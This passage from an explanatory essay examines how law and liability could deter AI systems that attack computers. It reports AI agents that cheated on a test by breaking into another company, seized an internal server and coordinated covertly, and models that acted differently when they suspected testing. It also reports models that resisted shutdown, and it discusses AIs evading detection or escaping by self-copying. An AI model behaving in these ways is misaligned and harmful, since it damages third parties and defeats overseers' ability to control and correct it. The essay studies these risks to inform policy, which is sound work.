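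Inspection works only if someone has the model and its records. Even then, most of the evidence is the model's own written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they could not have analysed the incident without that reasoning.

A developer can also correct a flaw in every copy of a model that it controls, whereas one criminal's decision to stop does not change the others. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. This gives some idea of what correction might achieve, but the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and models that suspect this generally do not attack. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

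OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack outside systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The company can easily apply this protection to every copy on its own computers, but anyone who steals the weights can run them without it. Retraining changes the weights themselves, though it doesn't affect copies that were already outside the company.

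The remaining argument is that deterrence never did much to stop human attackers either. Arrests are rare, and Lohn notes that cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them from retribution by their foreign victims. The threat of prison already does little to protect defenders from these criminals, so defenders would lose little if an AI ran the same attacks.

The argument is weaker for people whom the law deters from becoming attackers. AI systems with the same skills would not face prosecution, and their number could grow much faster than the number of skilled criminals. Training and supervision would have to keep these systems from attacking, as the law does with people.

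### Mistrust among agents and the people they need

Police damaged LockBit partly by making its affiliates afraid of one another and of their leader. They could not have done this to OpenAI's agents, which shared credentials and files through their message board and developed rules for settling conflicts between their actions. The agents did not have to divide any money, and none could get a shorter sentence by informing on the others.

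Defenders might disrupt such cooperation by corrupting the messages, much as they feed false lists of neighbours to peer-to-peer botnets. Shared credentials that stop working might do the same damage as the vanishing purchases in Gallo and colleagues' market experiment, even if the agents feel no fear. This is speculation, since the experiment involved only people. At least one of OpenAI's agents also checked that the credentials it had found were usable before it posted them, so planted ones might not spread far.

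Police can still deter any people an AI relies on. An AI that collected ransoms might need someone to launder the money, sell it access to a company's network or sign a contract for computers. Police can arrest these helpers, name them or offer them a reward for information. Some helpers may not know they are dealing with an AI, as the software maintainer in the AISI incident presumably did not. A warning could be enough to stop them, as it seems to have been for some young booter customers.

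Sanctions and victims' refusal to pay reduce the gain from an attack only if the attacker is after money. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get the solutions to their exercises, and there is no sign that they recruited or paid anyone. Their most important link to people was the developer that ran them.

### What remains of each means

The historical weights below are rough judgements, because there is too little evidence to divide law enforcement's estimated shares of the defenders' success among its individual methods.

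| Means | Historical weight | What remains against an AI attacker with no person behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers | Largest, especially against botnets; often brief against booters | Most of it while the AI needs machines that defenders can find and reach; little once it can copy itself elsewhere |
| Arrest | Small alone; larger when combined with a takedown or when the person is hard to replace | Shutdown, which can stop every copy under one developer's control but not published, stolen or hidden copies |
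| Threat of punishment | Short or doubtful effects on professionals, clearer ones on beginners; the general threat is unmeasured | No demonstrated effect on the AI itself; bans, obstacles and retraining may partly replace it |
| Distrust, naming and sanctions | Moderate against LockBit, with no visible fall in total ransomware victims | Pressure on human helpers and on ransom income, if the AI needs either; corrupting agents' messages is untested |
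| Identifying the source | Necessary for arrests and sanctions, but often slow | Very fast if the developer keeps records, searches them and comes forward; otherwise perhaps impossible |

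## Who can be punished instead

Shutting down a model stops its attacks but gives nobody a reason to prevent the next one. Several legal scholars therefore want AI attacks to bring penalties for someone with something to lose, whether that is the company that built the system, whoever runs it, or the AI itself. Penalties for companies look most promising, because companies have money and a reputation to protect. Penalties for an AI could work only if the AI counts them as a loss. None of the proposals does much about an AI that has no owner.

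### Why an AI attack may be nobody's crime

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target in July, and the law does not treat an AI as a person. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) uses the term in its title for an act that would be a crime if a human did it on purpose, but for which no human is criminally responsible. The paper's main example is a trading program whose owner tells it to make a profit, and which finds on its own that manipulating the market pays best.

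Companies can commit crimes, but usually only through a person. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that an American company is liable for crimes its employees commit in their jobs for its benefit, and an English company for crimes its senior managers commit within their authority. Prosecutors in both countries must show that a human had a guilty mind, so neither rule fits an AI that acted by itself.

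Responsibility is even harder to assign if the AI hires people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent could hire people through online job platforms to carry out separate parts of a crime. Someone who delivers a package may know nothing about the plan and so commit no crime, while the user who gave the AI its task may be anonymous. Krook would make users and hired workers liable for commonly known risks even without proof of fault. That might persuade workers to ask more questions, but police would still have to find the anonymous user.

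A victim can also sue for damages even if no crime was committed. Hugging Face chose instead to repair the damage with OpenAI. Slabe considers this choice rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, but it means victims' lawsuits may put little pressure on the largest developers.

### Making the developer liable

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals. The owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the damage it does even if the cage was sound. Under this rule, called strict liability, a victim would have to prove whose AI caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. In a forthcoming paper, Weil also proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

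Mihailis Diamantis, another legal scholar, would treat an AI much like an employee. If a company controls an AI and benefits from what it does, the AI's acts would count as the company's own, and existing corporate criminal law would apply. Courts would infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Whether OpenAI benefited from the July attack is also doubtful, since the agents were cheating on the company's own test.

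Slabe proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a legal threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. They would not need to show that the AI knew or intended anything. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. A company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

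The proposal is based on a British law from 2023. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The burden of proof falls on the company because it holds the evidence. After a conviction, a court could order the company to withdraw an AI model or to set up a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe expects few convictions but hopes that the threat of one will change what companies do beforehand.

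Much would depend on what courts consider reasonable. In a case like OpenAI's, they might ask why the company resumed its tests so soon after agents had taken control of an internal server. A company might also learn to produce convincing paperwork without making its systems much safer. A new offence could not apply to the July attack, because the American constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

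Strict liability avoids that problem, because good paperwork does not reduce the damages a company owes. It also gives a careful company a reason to run fewer dangerous tests. Slabe supports it for compensation but not for criminal convictions, arguing that convicting careful companies along with careless ones would weaken the stigma of a conviction and discourage useful work.

### What a company would spend on prevention

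In Becker's model, a company's gain from carelessness is the money it saves on safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards cost $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance that the company's AI breaks into another business from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A break-in costs the victim $30 million. The company buys the safeguards if they reduce its expected penalties by more than $2 million.

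| Rule | How often investigators identify the source | Yearly reduction in expected penalties | Does the company buy the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Any | $0 | No |
| Strict liability | Always | $2.7 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | Half the time | $1.35 million | No |
| Strict liability with double damages | Half the time | $2.7 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but the company has only $10 million | Always | $0.9 million | No |
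| Failure-to-prevent offence with a $60 million fine | Half the time | $3 million | Yes |

The second row, for example, is (0.10 − 0.01) × $30 million. In the last row, a company with the safeguards saves the whole expected fine of 0.10 × 0.5 × $60 million, assuming it can prove its defence and so pays no fine.

Higher penalties can make up for poor attribution, but only if the company can pay them. A start-up with $10 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage its AI does. Compulsory insurance could help, since the insurer would pay and would have a reason to check the company's safeguards.

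Liability could also make attribution worse. If each intrusion that OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed had cost the company $30 million, it would have had less reason to search its records and more reason to keep quiet. The law would therefore also have to require developers to keep and search records and report what they find, and the penalty for concealment would have to be larger than the damages they could avoid by hiding an attack.

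### Investigations and bills since July

Such a reporting duty was largely missing in July. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which found that new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

State attorneys general have used older laws. After the joint demand by fifteen states, Alabama used its consumer protection laws to subpoena OpenAI on 24 August. A state can use a subpoena to get internal records that a victim would struggle to obtain.

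Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news outlet Transformer. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Slabe says would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Incident reports would help with attribution, but Slabe points out that reporting rules cannot mark the conduct itself as wrong.

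Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That requirement would apply too late to prevent an attack like July's, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models internally. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Weil's proposal because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

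### Telling one AI from another

An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which Slabe cites, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. To punish the agents, a court would need to know which of the 700 did what, but it would not need to know this to fine OpenAI.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates the problem of connecting an AI's act to a human from the harder problem of telling AI agents apart. An agent can start copies of itself, pass work to another company's model and disappear when the task is done. If the copies share a goal, punishing one achieves little, because the others can carry on. If they compete with one another, punishing the wrong copy does not deter the one that attacked.

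Some models seem to respond differently when told that no other copy of them exists. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. When the researchers told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. A threat against one of a thousand copies may therefore have less effect than a threat against the last one.

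To avoid having to count AIs, Arbel and colleagues propose registering them under a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Named humans would own the A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. The AI in charge would hold a secret digital key and issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to read network settings or spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against a public register.

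The A-corp would be legally responsible for everything any copy did with its keys. If it caused harm, a court could take its money and, indirectly, the computing power it needs to run. An AI that needs these resources for its goals would have a reason to supervise its copies. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps with poor supervision to lose their assets and disappear, so that the remaining ones would behave more like single, law-abiding companies.

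This would work badly for A-corps with little to lose. An A-corp with $50,000 that causes $5 million in damage can pay for only 1 per cent of it. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested, though a court could make them pay more if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide fraud. Owners might also withdraw profits regularly, leaving the AI less to protect.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register voluntarily, since accident victims can't choose which AI harms them and some businesses would rather not ask about the AIs they deal with. They propose eventually making registration compulsory and requiring businesses to check it, as banks check their customers. An unregistered AI would then have trouble renting computers, though it could still try to steal computing power.

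### Making an AI bear the penalty

Even a perfect register would deter an AI only if the AI took penalties into account. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that an AI could do this without feeling guilt or fear. A system that chooses the action with the highest expected value can subtract penalties when it calculates that value, as they illustrate with their trading program.

Honest trading is worth 2 points to the program. Market manipulation is worth 10 points if nobody detects it and 8 if someone does, because detection damages the program's reputation. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, manipulation is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 points on average, so the program manipulates the market. If detection also brings a penalty of 100 points, the average falls to 9.6 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.4, and the program trades honestly. Any penalty above 38 points would make honest trading the better choice.

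The penalty works here because the program's designers gave it a financial goal and made it count losses. A fine would not deter a system like OpenAI's agents, which were not seeking money. For such a system, the value of the attack would stay at 9.6 regardless of the fine.

Nerantzi and Sartor would therefore require those who deploy AI agents to build in a mechanism for complying with the law. The agent could count expected penalties against an action or treat illegal acts as forbidden. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law likewise suggests punishing only people who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly to an AI. In practice, deterring the AI becomes another duty for its developer or operator.

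An AI that cares about its future may still ignore the threat of punishment if it expects to lose that future anyway. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that highly capable AI systems whose goals differ from their owners' will be in this position. The owner has strong reason to switch off or reprogram such a system even if it obeys the law, so the threat of further punishment adds little deterrence.

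In the trading example, suppose the program values staying in operation at 100 points, and the authorities shut it down if they catch it manipulating the market. This threat lowers its expected score by 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, which is more than the 7.6 points it gains by manipulating instead of trading honestly. But if it expects a 95 per cent chance of shutdown whatever it does, the threat lowers its expected score by only 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1 point, so it does better by manipulating.

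Salib and Goldstein propose letting such AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that they have something to lose. Humans and AI systems could then gain more from years of trade than from trying to destroy each other. They argue that a right not to be switched off would be less effective alone, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. They accept that catastrophic conflict could happen even with these rights.

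AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, and Kolt warns that giving them a stake in either creates new dangers. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Shutdown stopped OpenAI's agents in July, so it would be unwise to weaken it for a deterrent that nobody has shown to work.

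An AI with a stake in its own survival could also learn to hide. If the trading program could reduce its chance of detection from 20 to 2 per cent, it would lose only 2 points on average from the threat of shutdown, even if it did not otherwise expect to be shut down, so manipulation would be worthwhile again. Software could also test ways of avoiding detection much faster than people can.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It accepts that punishing an AI could deter others and express condemnation, but argues against doing so because of the drawbacks and the radical legal changes required. It prefers modest changes to criminal laws aimed at people, possibly with wider civil liability. This seems the better course for now, because a company can already lose money in court, while the effect of a penalty on an AI depends on how someone designed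 the AI.

### AI that nobody controls

All these proposals work best when investigators can trace the AI to an owner whom a court can reach and who can pay. But the owner may be bankrupt, unknown or in a safe haven, and even a solvent developer may no longer control the copy that attacks.

Anyone can download and run an openly released model. The offence Slabe describes counts public release as deployment, so prosecutors might be able to charge the developer if they can prove which model caused the harm. But the offence does not cover someone who only downloads the model, because that person did not develop it.

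If thieves take a model, a court might penalise the developer for guarding it badly. The thieves are ordinary criminals, and police would have the usual difficulty finding and arresting them. If the thieves then lost control of the model, even arresting them might not stop it.

An AI that copied itself onto hijacked computers would have no registered company and no assets that a court could seize. Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to prevent the first escape, especially if the damages could bankrupt them. After an escape, a court could make developers pay for the damage, but that would not stop the copies.
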